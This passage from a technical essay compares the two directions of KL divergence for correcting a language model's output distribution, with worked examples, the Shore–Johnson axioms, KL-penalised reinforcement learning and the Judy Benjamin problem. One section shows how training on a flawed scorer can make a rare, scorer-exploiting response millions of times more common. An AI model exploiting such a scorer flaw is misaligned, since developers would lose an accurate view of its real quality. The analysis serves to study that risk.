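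The M-projection, which minimizes the second direction, is therefore the acceptable model that gives the highest probability to a very large sample of the base model's text. *In Good Form* (Wroński, 2018) similarly observes that, for beliefs, minimizing KL(P‖Q) amounts to minimizing the expected inaccuracy of the new beliefs, as judged by the old ones and measured on a logarithmic scale. Some philosophers use this to argue for the M-projection.

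Suppose a behavior falls from 1% of the base model's output to nearly zero, or rises from one in a billion responses to 1%. In each case, the probabilities of all other outputs adjust but keep the same ratios to one another.

| Change | KL(Q‖P) | KL(P‖Q) |
|---|---|---|
| A behavior falls from 1% to zero | 0.010 | infinite |
| A behavior falls from 1% to one in a billion | 0.010 | 0.151 |
| A behavior rises from one in a billion to 1% | 0.151 | 0.010 |
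| A behavior rises from zero to 1% | infinite | 0.010 |

KL(Q‖P) penalizes losing an old behavior lightly and gaining a new one heavily, while KL(P‖Q) does the reverse. This gives developers a reason to use KL(Q‖P) if they mainly worry that the corrected model will start doing something strange, and KL(P‖Q) if they worry about losing a rare but useful skill.

However, neither divergence distinguishes good behavior from bad. The M-projection penalizes nearly eliminating anything the base model does, including the severe faults that the developer wants to remove. That is why so many of these faults remained in the second table.

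The difference matters most when the developer asks for a higher average score. Suppose half of the base model's responses have a quality score of 0 and half have a score of 1, except for one in a billion that scores 10, perhaps because it exploits a flaw in the scorer. The average is about 0.5, and the developer wants it to be 1.

To meet this request, the model must sometimes give the rare response, because the others score at most 1 and some of those it gives still score 0. The I-projection assigns a probability of 14.2% to responses that score 0, 84.3% to those that score 1 and 1.6% to the rare response, which scores 10. Under the M-projection, the corresponding probabilities are 45%, 50% and 5%. The M-projection barely changes the probabilities of the ordinary responses, and the improvement comes from making the rare response 50 million times as likely.

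If the base model gave the rare response only once in 10³⁰ times, the I-projection would use it in about 0.015% of responses. The M-projection would still use it in 5%, because KL(P‖Q) puts almost no weight on outputs that are almost absent from the base model. This makes the M-projection risky when a developer trains on a score that rates some rare, bad output highly. The I-projection is safer, but it can also make such an output much more common. When the original rate was one in a billion, the I-projection raised it to 1.6%, a 16-million-fold increase.

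### Existence, uniqueness and the Pythagorean relation

Csiszar (1975) established in *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems* that an I-projection exists under mild conditions. The set of acceptable distributions must be convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of two of its members, and closed, meaning that a sequence of acceptable distributions can't converge to an unacceptable one. At least one member must also have a finite divergence from P. The I-projection is then unique because KL(Q‖P) is strictly convex in Q. If two acceptable distributions tied for the lowest value, their even mixture would also be acceptable and would have a lower value.

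Constraints on averages meet these conditions whenever there are finitely many possible outputs and the base model could have produced outputs that satisfy the request. *The Boltzmann structure of sampling* (2026) gives the argument for the finite case. The request fails only if it is impossible, such as an average severity of 11, or if it requires outputs that have zero probability under the base model.

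Csiszar also shows that the I-projection gives an output zero probability only if every acceptable distribution with a finite divergence does too. So when Q can be any distribution that satisfies the constraint, the I-projection may make a category of output extremely rare, but it removes only what the constraint forces it to. Machine learning textbooks often warn that minimizing KL(Q‖P) drops whole categories of output. That warning applies when Q must come from a restricted family of distributions, such as bell curves with a single peak.

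The same paper treats KL divergence as an analogue of squared distance. In a right triangle, the squares of the two shorter sides add up to the square of the longest. Let Q* be the I-projection, and let R be any other distribution with the required average. Then

KL(R‖P) = KL(R‖Q*) + KL(Q*‖P)

The proof uses the tilt formula, which gives log(Q*(x)/P(x)) = λf(x) − log Z. The average of the right-hand side depends only on the average score, which is m under both R and Q*, so log(Q*/P) has the same average under both distributions. Its average under Q* is KL(Q*‖P), and its average under R is KL(R‖P) − KL(R‖Q*). Therefore KL(R‖P) = KL(R‖Q*) + KL(Q*‖P).

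In the severity example, the repaired model that results from cutting only the severe faults has a divergence of 0.0067 from the base model. Any model with an average severity of 0.10 must diverge from the base model by at least 0.0055, and the remaining 0.0012 is the repaired model's divergence from the I-projection. A developer can use the relation to split the divergence of any model that meets the request into a necessary part and an excess.

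For general convex constraints, Csiszar proves only that KL(R‖P) is at least as large as the sum. Equality holds when there are finitely many outputs and the constraints are on averages. He also constructs an example with infinitely many outputs and infinitely many constraints in which equality fails.

*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) also uses the relation to find the exponential tilt of P that best predicts a fixed R, meaning the tilt that minimizes the divergence of R from it. This is the tilt whose average score matches R's. So for any model R with an average severity of 0.10, the tilt that best predicts its outputs is the I-projection from the first table.

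The M-projection onto a constraint on averages has no such exact relation. In the severity example, KL(P‖Q) is 0.00856 for the I-projection and 0.00795 for the M-projection. Adding the M-projection's divergence from the I-projection, 0.00034, to its 0.00795 gives 0.00829, which is short of the I-projection's 0.00856. *Geometric Aspects of Data-Processing of Markov Chains* (2022) restates a Pythagorean inequality for the M-projection, but it applies to sets that are convex on a logarithmic scale, and constraints on averages generally don't produce such sets.

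The M-projection is still unique when every output has a positive probability under P and some acceptable distribution also gives every output a positive probability. The reciprocal formula gives this projection. Since P(x)/Q(x) equals λ₀ + λf(x), its average under any acceptable R is λ₀ + λm, which is 1, and the average of R(x)/Q(x) under P is the same. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithm, so the average of log(R(x)/Q(x)) under P is at most log 1, or zero. Therefore, no acceptable R gives the base model's outputs a higher average log probability than Q does.

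### Bans

Requiring the average severity to be exactly zero bans all faults. The I-projection is then the original model P conditioned on no faults, and there is no M-projection because KL(P‖Q) is infinite for every model Q that satisfies the ban.

KL(P‖Q) is infinite for every acceptable repair, so it can't be used to rank them. One repair might keep the sound responses in their old proportions, and another might replace them all with a single sentence. The second is a much bigger change, and its KL(Q‖P) is correspondingly larger.

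Approaching the ban gradually solves part of the problem. Suppose the developer allows a small total fault rate, e, and keeps lowering it toward zero. The M-projections then approach conditioning, as they do for any event constraint. But the lowest possible KL(P‖Q) grows without limit. It is about 0.37 when e is one in a thousand, 1.06 at one in a million, and 1.75 at one in a billion.

Wroński uses "a limit argument" in this sense when he says that conditioning follows from both directions of KL. The limit also works for a request that combines a ban with an average. It approaches the distribution that results from conditioning on the ban and then taking the M-projection for the average. A developer who prefers KL(P‖Q) needs this additional rule to handle bans.

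### Shore and Johnson's argument for the I-projection

The comparison so far leaves the choice to the developer's priorities. Shore and Johnson (1978), in *Axiomatic Derivation of the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, try to settle it by logic. Earlier defenses of the I-projection relied on the properties of entropy as a measure of uncertainty. Shore and Johnson instead set out requirements for the updating procedure, all based on one principle, that different ways of solving the same problem should give the same result. Applied to model correction, their four axioms are:

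- Uniqueness: the same base model and the same constraint always give the same corrected model.
- Invariance: the result does not depend on the coordinates in which someone describes the outputs.
- System independence: if two parts of the output are independent under the base model, and each constraint concerns only one part, then correcting the parts separately gives the same result as correcting them together.
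- Subset independence: if the outputs fall into separate cells, and the constraints concern the proportions inside each cell, then correcting each cell by itself gives the same proportions as correcting the whole distribution.

The proof first shows that uniqueness, invariance and subset independence together imply that the procedure minimizes something equivalent to Σ Q(x) h( Q(x)/P(x) ) for some function h. Both directions of KL have this form, with h(t) = log t for KL(Q‖P) and h(t) = −(log t)/t for KL(P‖Q), so without system independence the axioms do not distinguish the I-projection from the M-projection.

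Let t be the ratio Q/P for an output. At the minimum, some function u(t), which depends on the projection, equals a constant plus a multiple of the score. If we correct two independent parts separately, their ratios t₁ and t₂ multiply to give the ratio for the combined output. If we correct them together, their scores add. System independence requires both methods to give the same result, so u must turn a product of ratios into a sum. The I-projection meets this requirement because its u is the logarithm, up to a constant. The M-projection has u(t) = −1/t, which does not turn products into sums, so correcting two independent parts together can make them statistically dependent.

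Shore and Johnson conclude that minimizing any function not equivalent to KL(Q‖P) leads to inconsistency. Whether to accept this strong conclusion depends on how compelling the third axiom is.

Caticha defends the same method with a more conservative motivation. In *Information and Entropy*, Caticha (2007) adopts a "Principle of Minimal Updating", under which beliefs change only as much as new information requires. In *Entropic Inference*, Caticha (2010) argues that requirements about what not to change are the most objective kind, because there are many ways to change beliefs but only one way to keep them the same.

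Under his first axiom, locality, information that does not concern a region of possibilities should not change the probabilities conditional on being in that region. The region's total probability can still change. In the severity example, sound responses keep their proportions under both projections, but their total rises from 0.90 to 0.919 under one and 0.925 under the other. A principle of minimal updating can therefore allow changes that a developer would not consider minimal.

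### Uffink's objection

The philosopher of physics Jos Uffink raised the objection in *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?*, arguing that the uniqueness proofs are flawed or rest on unreasonably strong assumptions. He finds that a wider class of rules, those that maximize Rényi entropies, also satisfies the reasonable part of the requirements.

Jizba and Korbel (2018), in *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference*, trace the problem to the axiom of system independence. As stated in words, the axiom requires that treating independent information about two systems separately or jointly should give the same result. The proof uses a stronger assumption, that the joint result must be the product of the two separate results. But "having no information about interaction" is not the same as knowing that there is none. Ferro, Pos and Somazzi (2025),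 in *Generalized Maximum Entropy*, call the version in words "system independence" and the version in the proof "strong system independence". They recommend other entropies for strongly correlated systems and give examples from ecology and economics.

Under the weaker reading, a whole family of rules survives. Caticha writes it with a parameter η. In the notation used here, each rule minimizes

[ Σ Q(x) ( Q(x)/P(x) )^η − 1 ] / ( η(η + 1) )

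As η approaches 0 this becomes KL(Q‖P), and as η approaches −1 it becomes KL(P‖Q). Caticha's version of the axiom takes the independence of the two systems as given, so the procedure chooses only among product distributions. The M-projection satisfies this version but fails Shore and Johnson's, in which the procedure may choose any joint distribution and must arrive at the product without assuming independence.

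Jizba and Korbel exclude the M-projection's counterpart from their family. When the base distribution is uniform, minimizing KL(P‖Q) is the same as maximizing the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities, called the Burg entropy. They say Burg entropy violates the requirement that the answer be the uniform distribution when there is no information. This seems mistaken, because probabilities that add up to one have the largest sum of logarithms when they are all equal.

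One argument against the standard rule is that, for some measurements on a pair of particles, maximizing the usual entropy implies that the particles are entangled, even though an unentangled state would explain the data equally well. This example is a good warning against treating the rule's output as a discovery about the particles. It is weaker as a counterexample to system independence, because the measurement concerns both particles jointly and the axiom covers only information about each one separately.

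Caticha accepts that two systems are not enough to single out η = 0 and adds an argument from large numbers. If the base model generates a batch of N responses, the probability that the batch has frequencies F shrinks roughly like exp(−N · KL(F‖P)) as N grows. Nearly all batches with an average severity of 0.10 therefore have frequencies close to those of the I-projection, which are about 91.9% sound responses, 7.9% mild faults and 0.2% severe ones.

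The I-projection therefore describes the base model's responses in large batches that happen to have the required average. The exponential factor in the probability of such a batch is about 0.4% for 1,000 responses and 10⁻²⁴ for 10,000, so nobody could find one of the larger batches by repeated sampling.

The argument shows which distribution to expect if a batch from P has an unusual average, but not that a developer who wants to change P should imitate such batches. Still, Uffink's objection has less force for model correction than for inference. A scientist who has no information about how two systems interact should hesitate to conclude that they are independent. A developer already has the base model, and if two features of its responses are independent, keeping them so is part of leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Strong system independence is therefore reasonable to want, though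 not logically required.

### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Developers often correct language models with reinforcement learning, which gives each response x that the model generates a numerical reward r(x) and adjusts the model to increase the average reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain why the reward alone is a poor objective. If one sequence has the highest reward, the model maximizes the average by producing that sequence every time. This would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because variety adds nothing to the objective. They cite experiments in translation, summarization and other tasks in which models trained this way produced less fluent and less diverse text.

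The usual remedy subtracts a penalty for moving away from the base model. Training then tries to maximize

J(Q) = (average of r under Q) − β KL(Q‖P)

where β > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. The optimum is another exponential tilt:

Q*(x) = P(x) exp( r(x)/β ) / Z

To check this, rearrange the formula as r(x) = β log( Q*(x)/P(x) ) + β log Z and substitute it into the objective. The result is

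J(Q) = β log Z − β KL(Q‖Q*)

The first term does not depend on Q, and the second is zero only when Q equals Q*. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves the same result and notes that any other model falls short by an amount proportional to its KL divergence from the optimum. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) derives the tilt using a Lagrangian.

The formula matches the I-projection for an average score when r(x)/β equals λf(x), apart from a constant. In the severity example, the developer can set the reward to minus the severity. Since λ was −0.156, the penalty strength β that meets the target is 1/0.156, or about 6.4. With β = 10 the average severity falls only to 0.12, and with β = 1 it falls to about 0.035, well below the target.

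Every optimum of this kind is the I-projection under the constraint that the average reward equal the value reached at that optimum. Computing an I-projection means fixing a target average and solving for the strength of the tilt. Reinforcement learning fixes the strength through β instead, so a developer with a specific target has to adjust β until the average reward matches it.

The match also requires the reward to be the score used in the constraint. Suppose the reward is −1 for any fault, mild or severe, and 0 otherwise. With β at about 1.44, the average severity is again 0.10, but the probabilities are 0.947, 0.047 and 0.005. Severe faults are more than twice as common as under the I-projection, and KL(Q‖P) is 0.0148 instead of 0.0055. This distribution is the I-projection for a different constraint, which fixes the total fault rate at 5.3%. If the reward also includes points for style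 or length, the optimum changes those too.

A finite reward cannot ban an output, because exp(r/β) is never zero. A penalty of 10 on a banned output with β = 1 multiplies its probability by about 0.000045 before renormalization, which may not be enough. Conditioning is the limit as the penalty on banned outputs grows without bound.

With many prompts, the optimum tilts each prompt's response distribution by the same rule, with a separate Z for each prompt. This is the I-projection when users determine how often each prompt occurs and the developer constrains the average over all prompts. If each prompt has to reach the target average on its own, β generally differs between prompts.

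Korbak, Perez and Buckley mention an earlier experiment in which the average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of KL(Q‖P) during training, a pattern their account does not yet explain. The tilt formula does predict this for small changes. A slight tilt of strength λ raises the average score by about λ times the score's variance and has a divergence of about λ² times half that variance, so the gain is proportional to the square root of the divergence. The formula's prediction for small changes does not explain why the pattern should persist through larger changes, or in a network that has not reached the optimum.

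A penalty in the other direction leads to the M-projection. If the developer subtracts β KL(P‖Q) from the average reward, the condition for the optimum becomes

Q(x) = β P(x) / ( μ − r(x) )

where μ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. With minus the severity as the reward, this is the reciprocal formula again, and β of about 3.7 gives the M-projection in the first table. The penalty has a simple form in practice: apart from a constant, it is the ordinary next-token training loss on text sampled from the base model. A developer who mixes such text into the training to preserve old skills is therefore using KL(P‖Q), and one who penalizes the corrected model's own responses for being improbable under the base model is using KL(Q‖P).

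## The Judy Benjamin problem: correcting behavior in one context only

A context constraint fixes the fault rate within one situation but not how often that situation occurs. Minimizing KL divergence in one direction makes the situation rarer, while minimizing it in the other leaves its frequency unchanged. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen introduced the problem with a story about a lost soldier.

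### The story

In *A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics*, van Fraassen (1981) tested the I-projection, which he called Infomin, as a rule for changing beliefs. He had written sympathetically about it and knew that it reproduces conditioning and Jeffrey's rule. He tried it on a kind of constraint that those two rules don't cover.

Judy Benjamin, the heroine of the film *Private Benjamin*, is on the Blue side in a war game. Her patrol has to scout a swamp with a Blue region and a Red region, each containing a Headquarters Company Area and a Second Company Area. They can't understand the map and soon get lost. They radio their own headquarters and describe what they remember of their movements. The duty officer doesn't know whether they have strayed into Red territory, but says before the radio goes dead that if they have, the probability is 3/4 that they are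 in the Red Headquarters Company Area.

Before the call, Judy gave each of the four areas a probability of 1/4. She trusts the officer, so her new beliefs Q must satisfy

Q(Red HQ given Red) = 3/4

In *Laws and Symmetry*, van Fraassen (1989) reports that since 1980 he had asked classes and conference audiences what probability Judy should now give to being in Blue territory. The overwhelming first response was that it should stay at 1/2.

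The running example has the same structure. Red territory corresponds to situation A, in which the model cites a source. The Red Headquarters Company Area corresponds to a real citation, the Red Second Company Area to a false one, and Blue territory to no citation. The developer wants the fault rate within A to fall from one half to one quarter, so three quarters of the responses that cite a source should cite a real one. Every number below for Judy therefore also applies to the developer's case.

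Giving a probability of 3/4 to the statement "we are either in Blue territory or in Red HQ" does not capture the officer's message as an event constraint, because the statement already had that probability. Judy would change nothing, and Red HQ would still have a probability of only 1/2 given Red. Eva and colleagues make the same point with a message of even odds, which would tell Judy what she already believed. Giving the either-or statement a probability of 1/2 would still change her beliefs considerably.

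In *Laws and Symmetry*, van Fraassen shows that any rule that depends only on the old probabilities and a constraint of this kind must set new total probabilities for the cells the constraint mentions and then apply Jeffrey's rule. The cells here are Red HQ, Red Second and Blue. The officer's message fixes the ratio between the two Red cells at 3 to 1, so only the total probability of Red remains open.

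### The I-projection, step by step

Written as an average, the constraint gives Red HQ a score of 1/4, Red Second −3/4 and Blue 0, and requires an average of zero. The tilt formula for the I-projection then gives these weights before normalization:

Red HQ: ¼ exp(λ/4)

Red Second: ¼ exp(−3λ/4)

Blue: ½

The ratio of the first weight to the second is exp(λ), which must equal 3 under the constraint. The weights are therefore about 0.329, 0.110 and 0.500, which sum to 0.939. Dividing by this total gives 0.351 for Red HQ, 0.117 for Red Second and 0.533 for Blue (van Fraassen prints the last figure as 0.532).

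So after a message that concerns only Red territory, Judy is more confident that she is in Blue territory. The effect grows with the odds. If the officer had announced 7 to 1, the probability of Blue would be 0.58. For odds of n to 1, the probabilities of Red Second, Red HQ and Blue are in the ratio

1 : n : 2n^(n/(n+1))

For large n this ratio approaches 1 : n : 2n, so the probability of Blue approaches 2/3. Van Fraassen remarked that the danger of being in the enemy's headquarters area seemed to lead Judy into "wishful thinking", and that she did more of it as the danger grew.

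### How much rarer the context becomes

A general formula explains the result. Let a be the old probability of the context A and a′ its new probability. Let d be the KL divergence, inside A alone, of the new conditional probabilities from the old ones. For Judy,

d = ¾ log(3/2) + ¼ log(1/2) ≈ 0.131

If nothing changes in the proportions outside A, the total divergence splits into two parts:

KL(Q‖P) = [ a′ log(a′/a) + (1 − a′) log((1 − a′)/(1 − a)) ] + a′ d

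The part in brackets measures the change in how often A occurs. The last term measures the change inside A, and it carries the weight a′ because KL(Q‖P) is an average over the corrected model's outputs. Setting the derivative with respect to a′ to zero gives

a′/(1 − a′) = exp(−d) · a/(1 − a)

The I-projection multiplies the weight of the context by exp(−d) and then normalizes. In Judy's case exp(−0.131) is 0.877, so the odds of Red to Blue fall from 1 to 0.877 and the probability of Red falls from 0.500 to 0.467.

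Moving the probability of A slightly from its old value can always lower the total divergence. A small change adds an amount proportional to its square to the bracketed part, but reduces the last term by an amount proportional to the change itself. For Judy, lowering Red from 0.500 to 0.467 adds about 0.0021 to the bracketed part and subtracts about 0.0043 from the last term. The total divergence is 0.0633 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), compared with 0.0654 if Red stays at 1/2. The I-projection therefore removes citations from 33 responses in every thousand to make the divergence about 3% smaller.

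Since d is positive whenever the conditional probabilities change, a correction in either direction makes the context rarer. Grove and Halpern (2013), in *Probability Update*, find it highly counterintuitive that Blue becomes more probable whatever odds the officer announces, unless they are even. The result is odd for a developer too. Suppose that half of the model's citations include a page number. Asking for page numbers in three quarters of them makes the model cite less often, and asking for them in only one quarter reduces citations by exactly the same amount.

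The size of the effect depends on how far the conditional probability has to move. In the table below, the model enters A in half of its responses before the correction.

| Fault rate within A | d | Factor exp(−d) | New probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 25% | 0.131 | 0.877 | 0.467 |
| 10% to 1% | 0.071 | 0.931 | 0.482 |
| 10% to 0% | 0.105 | 0.900 | 0.474 |
| 10% to 50% | 0.511 | 0.600 | 0.375 |
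| 90% to 10% | 1.758 | 0.172 | 0.147 |

In the third row, the factor equals the share of responses in A that were sound, which is what conditioning on no fault would give. The last row is the worrying one, because if a model handles a situation badly nine times out of ten and the developer asks for one time in ten, the I-projection meets that target mostly by making the situation much less likely to occur.

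The factor doesn't depend on how common the context was. With Judy's factor of 0.877, a context with a probability of 90% falls to 88.8%, and one with a probability of 1% falls to about 0.88%. A rare context therefore loses a larger share of its probability than a common one, about an eighth in this example.

### Why the M-projection leaves the context alone

The other direction of KL divergence splits in the same way, but with the base model's probabilities as weights:

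KL(P‖Q) = [ a log(a/a′) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − a′)) ] + a d₁ + (1 − a) d₂

Here d₁ is the KL divergence of the old conditional probabilities inside A from the new ones, and d₂ is the same quantity outside A. The constraint doesn't restrict behavior outside A, so d₂ can be zero. The divergence d₁ is smallest when the relative probabilities among the faulty responses, and among the sound ones, stay the same. The required fault rate then determines its value. The weight on d₁ is a, the base model's probability of A, which doesn't depend on Q, so only the bracketed part remains to be minimized. It is zero when a′ equals a and positive otherwise, so the M-projection leaves the probability of A unchanged.

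This holds for any required rate strictly between zero and one. Wroński confirms it for Judy with a short calculation. Call her new probabilities 3p for Red HQ, p for Red Second and 1 − 4p for Blue. Minimizing KL(P‖Q) then means minimizing

−0.25 log(3p) − 0.25 log(p) − 0.5 log(1 − 4p)

The derivative is zero when 1 − 4p = 4p, so p = 1/8. The probabilities are then 0.375 for Red HQ, 0.125 for Red Second and 0.5 for Blue, which is the answer that van Fraassen's audiences gave.

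The two projections differ in how they weight the change inside A. KL(Q‖P) weights it by the probability that the corrected model Q enters A, so lowering that probability can reduce the total. KL(P‖Q) weights it by the probability that the base model P enters A, which is fixed, so making Q enter A less often does not reduce the total.

Douven and Romeijn (2009), in *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem*, reach the same answer from Jeffrey's rule. Philosophers had generally taken Judy's case to show that Jeffrey's rule was not enough. Douven and Romeijn argue that it is, once Judy decides that the message is irrelevant to whether she is in Red territory. They use a special case of the rule, Adams conditioning, which they take from the philosopher Richard Bradley. If r is the new probability of B given A, the new probability of any statement C is

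Q(C) = P(C and not A) + P(A) · [ r P(C | A and B) + (1 − r) P(C | A and not B) ]

For Judy, Adams conditioning is Jeffrey's rule with totals of 3/8 for Red HQ, 1/8 for Red Second and 1/2 for Blue. It needs only r because it keeps the total for A at its old value. Douven and Romeijn find that minimizing KL(P‖Q), a measure of distance, yields the same results.

### Other measures of closeness

Other f-divergences give still more answers. Eva and colleagues derive the new probability of the context for four of them, including both directions of KL. The Hellinger distance is the sum of (√Q(x) − √P(x))², and the χ²-divergence is the sum of (Q(x) − P(x))²/P(x). Their formulas give these results for Judy:

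| Measure | Factor on the odds of Red | Red HQ | Red Second | Blue | Red in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(Q‖P), the I-projection | 0.877 | 0.351 | 0.117 | 0.533 | 0.467 |
| Hellinger distance | 0.933 | 0.362 | 0.121 | 0.517 | 0.483 |
| χ²-divergence | 0.800 | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.556 | 0.444 |
| KL(P‖Q), the M-projection | 1.000 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

All four measures agree with Jeffrey's rule, so something else has to decide between them. Van Fraassen raised this difficulty himself in a 1986 sequel with R. I. G. Hughes and Gilbert Harman. They compared the I-projection with two rival rules. Both rivals also reproduce Jeffrey's rule and look just as conservative, as Eva and colleagues recount, but all three rules give Judy different probabilities. One rival, MTP, comes from an analogy with quantum mechanics. It maximizes the transition probability between two states, which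 for ordinary distributions is the square of Σ √(P(x)Q(x)). This is equivalent to minimizing the Hellinger distance.

In *Laws and Symmetry*, van Fraassen says that the three rules appear to satisfy his symmetry requirements equally well. He takes seriously the possibility that rationality does not dictate any one answer to Judy's question. He also cites a theorem by Rodney Johnson, who co-wrote Shore and Johnson's axioms. Johnson required, among other things, that the divergences of two independent parts add up to the divergence of the whole. Only the two KL divergences and their weighted sums meet his requirements. Judy can therefore give Red any probability from 0.467 to 0.500 and still satisfy them. Weighting the two divergences equally gives 0.484.

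A test on the function f shows which way a given measure moves the context. Start with the context at its old probability, and let t be the ratio of new to old conditional probability for each outcome inside it. The divergence changes, as the context becomes slightly more probable, at the rate

(average of t f′(t) under the old conditional probabilities) − f′(1)

Because the average of t is 1, Jensen's inequality makes this rate positive or zero if t f′(t) is convex, so the divergence falls when the context becomes rarer. The KL divergence KL(Q‖P), the Hellinger distance and the χ²-divergence all meet this condition. For KL(P‖Q), f(t) is −log t and t f′(t) is always −1, so the rate is zero and the context's probability does not change.

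The test also shows that KL(P‖Q), which the M-projection minimizes, is the only smooth f-divergence that always preserves the frequency of the context. An f-divergence preserves this frequency for every possible correction only if t f′(t) is a straight line. The only strictly convex functions with that property are positive multiples of −log t, apart from an added multiple of t − 1 that has no effect on the divergence.

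When t f′(t) is concave, the correction makes the context more common. Eva and colleagues mention such measures but describe them as mathematically quite complex, though at least one is simple. Swapping P and Q in the χ²-divergence gives the sum of (Q(x) − P(x))²/Q(x), and minimizing it raises Judy's probability of being in Red territory to 0.536. This measure is also an f-divergence and, like the others, agrees with Jeffrey's rule.

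With squared Euclidean distance, the answer again depends on how finely one divides the outcomes. Wroński calculates that the probability of Blue is 7/13 (0.538) if Blue territory counts as one cell and 5/9 (0.556) if it counts as two.

### Williams's objection

The M-projection gives the answer that most people expected, but it faces an objection that the philosopher Peter Williams put to van Fraassen while the 1981 paper was in press. If the officer had announced a probability of 1 instead of 3/4, he would in effect have told Judy that she was not in the Red Second Company Area. Conditioning on that leaves three equally probable areas, two of which are Blue, so the probability of Blue should be 2/3. The answer should approach this value as the announced odds grow.

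The I-projection passes the test. Van Fraassen suggested in a footnote that continuity might supply the justification that Infomin still lacked and remove the initial misgivings about its answer. By 1989 he thought that Williams had found the main flaw in the view that Blue should stay at 1/2. With Hughes and Harman, he had already turned Williams's point into the principle that a rule must agree with conditioning when the announced probability is 0 or 1. Grove and Halpern observe that treating 0 and 1 as special cases can't save the popular answer unless one accepts a discontinuous rule.

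Here is the probability of Red under each measure as the odds grow.

| Announced odds | KL(Q‖P) | Hellinger | χ² | KL(P‖Q) | χ² with P and Q swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 0.467 | 0.483 | 0.444 | 0.500 | 0.536 |
| 7 to 1 | 0.422 | 0.454 | 0.390 | 0.500 | 0.602 |
| 999 to 1 | 0.335 | 0.347 | 0.334 | 0.500 | 0.941 |
| Limit | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |

The first three measures approach the result of conditioning, so Williams's objection isn't specific to the I-projection. It does count against KL(P‖Q), which leaves Judy's probability of being in Red territory unchanged. The swapped χ² does much worse, because it makes her more certain that she is in Red territory the closer she comes to ruling out one of the Red areas.

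The failure of KL(P‖Q) may seem to contradict an earlier result, that M-projections approach conditioning as a fault rate approaches zero. That result concerned an event constraint, which lowers the overall probability of Red Second. The officer's message is a context constraint, which lowers the probability of Red Second given Red. Compare the M-projections for one request of each kind, chosen so that both leave Red Second with the same small probability:

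| Request | Red HQ | Red Second | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q(Red HQ given Red) = 0.999 | 0.4995 | 0.0005 | 0.5000 |
| Q(Red Second) = 0.0005 | 0.3332 | 0.0005 | 0.6663 |

As the context constraint and the event constraint become stricter, both end in the same ban. Under the M-projection, the probability of Blue approaches 1/2 with the context constraint but 2/3 with the event constraint. Under the I-projection, it approaches 2/3 with both.

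Eva and colleagues state a corollary that every f-divergence agrees with conditioning when Q(B given A) = 1. For the inverse KL this holds only in the limit, and only if one approaches this value through event constraints. If one approaches it through the context constraints that their paper is about, the context keeps its old probability all the way to the limit. Their appendix does note that the inverse KL leaves the context fixed only when the required probability is below 1.

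Their position therefore leads to the jump that Williams warns against. In the running example, if a developer lowered the rate of false citations within A to one in a million, the model would still cite a source in 50% of its responses. Lowering the rate to exactly zero would cut this to 33.3%.

Eva and colleagues treat the two cases differently because a probability of 1 rules out some of the ways Judy could be in Red territory, whereas a probability below 1 only redistributes belief among them. The distinction is real for someone who learns facts about the world. But asking for one false citation in a million citing responses is almost the same as asking for none, and it is hard to see why a developer would accept such different models for the two requests.

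One can also answer Williams's objection by denying that certainty requires conditioning. Grove and Halpern let Judy treat the officer's number as a report of what headquarters believes, rounded within a small margin. An announced probability of 1 then means "very close to 1" and doesn't strictly exclude the Red Second Company Area. Under their assumptions about what Judy expects headquarters to believe, the probability of Blue stays at 1/2 whatever number she hears, including 1. Douven and Romeijn likewise doubt that learning "if you are in Red territory, you are in the headquarters area" should always make Red less probable. Whether they are right about Judy depends on how she should interpret the message, which is more a question about evidence than about distance.

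A developer has no message to interpret and can decide what the ban should mean. "Never cite a false source" may mean discarding the faulty responses, in which case conditioning is correct and the model will cite less often. It may also mean "cite as often as before, and always cite a real source". This second meaning gives the same 0%, 50% and 50% as imaging did when it replaced each false source with a real one. The M-projection reaches these figures along the context route without a jump. No rule can hold the context fixed at every rate above zero, condition at zero, and never jump.

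### Fixing the context's probability by request

The disagreement among f-divergences disappears if the developer specifies the one number that the context constraint leaves open. Eva and colleagues prove that when the constraint Q(A) = P(A) accompanies the constraint on B given A, every f-divergence leads to the same distribution, and that this is the one the inverse KL gives without the extra constraint. (As with Jeffrey's rule, a measure that is not strictly convex may allow other distributions to tie with it.)

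The proof needs little beyond Jeffrey's rule. If the probability of A is fixed at a and the fault rate within A is fixed at r, then faulty responses in A have total probability ar, sound responses in A have a(1 − r), and everything else has 1 − a. The context constraint therefore becomes three event constraints on a partition, and f-divergences give the same solution under such constraints. In the running example the totals are 12.5%, 37.5% and 50%. The same argument works if the developer wants A to have some other probability, so a request for fewer false citations and slightly more citations overall has an equally definite answer.

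The extra constraint, which keeps the probability of A at one half, raises KL(Q‖P) from 0.0633 to 0.0654. This increase is small, but it grows with the correction. When the fault rate within A falls from 90% to 10%, keeping A at one half raises the divergence from 0.534 to 0.879.

Douven and Romeijn think it matters little whether the fixed probability of the context is an explicit input or part of the updating rule. That is right for Judy's problem alone, because both give the same numbers. The choice matters more to a developer who has other requests. Adopting KL(P‖Q) as a general rule to protect contexts also means accepting its treatment of average scores, which left far more severe faults than the I-projection did. An explicit constraint on the context protects it and leaves the developer free to use KL(Q‖P) for everything else.

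## Should the probability of the context move? The philosophers' arguments

Philosophers still disagree about whether Judy should change her probability of being in Red territory. Most of their arguments are about what the officer's message is evidence of. A developer's request is an instruction, so an argument that is sound for Judy may not apply to a language model.

### Why the context might stay fixed

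Douven and Romeijn place three requirements on Judy's new beliefs. Given that she is in Red territory, the Headquarters Company Area must be three times as probable as the Second Company Area. Her beliefs conditional on Red HQ, on Red Second and on Blue must not change. Her probability of Red must not change either, because nothing in the message seems relevant to it. Only one set of probabilities meets all three, and it keeps Red at 1/2.

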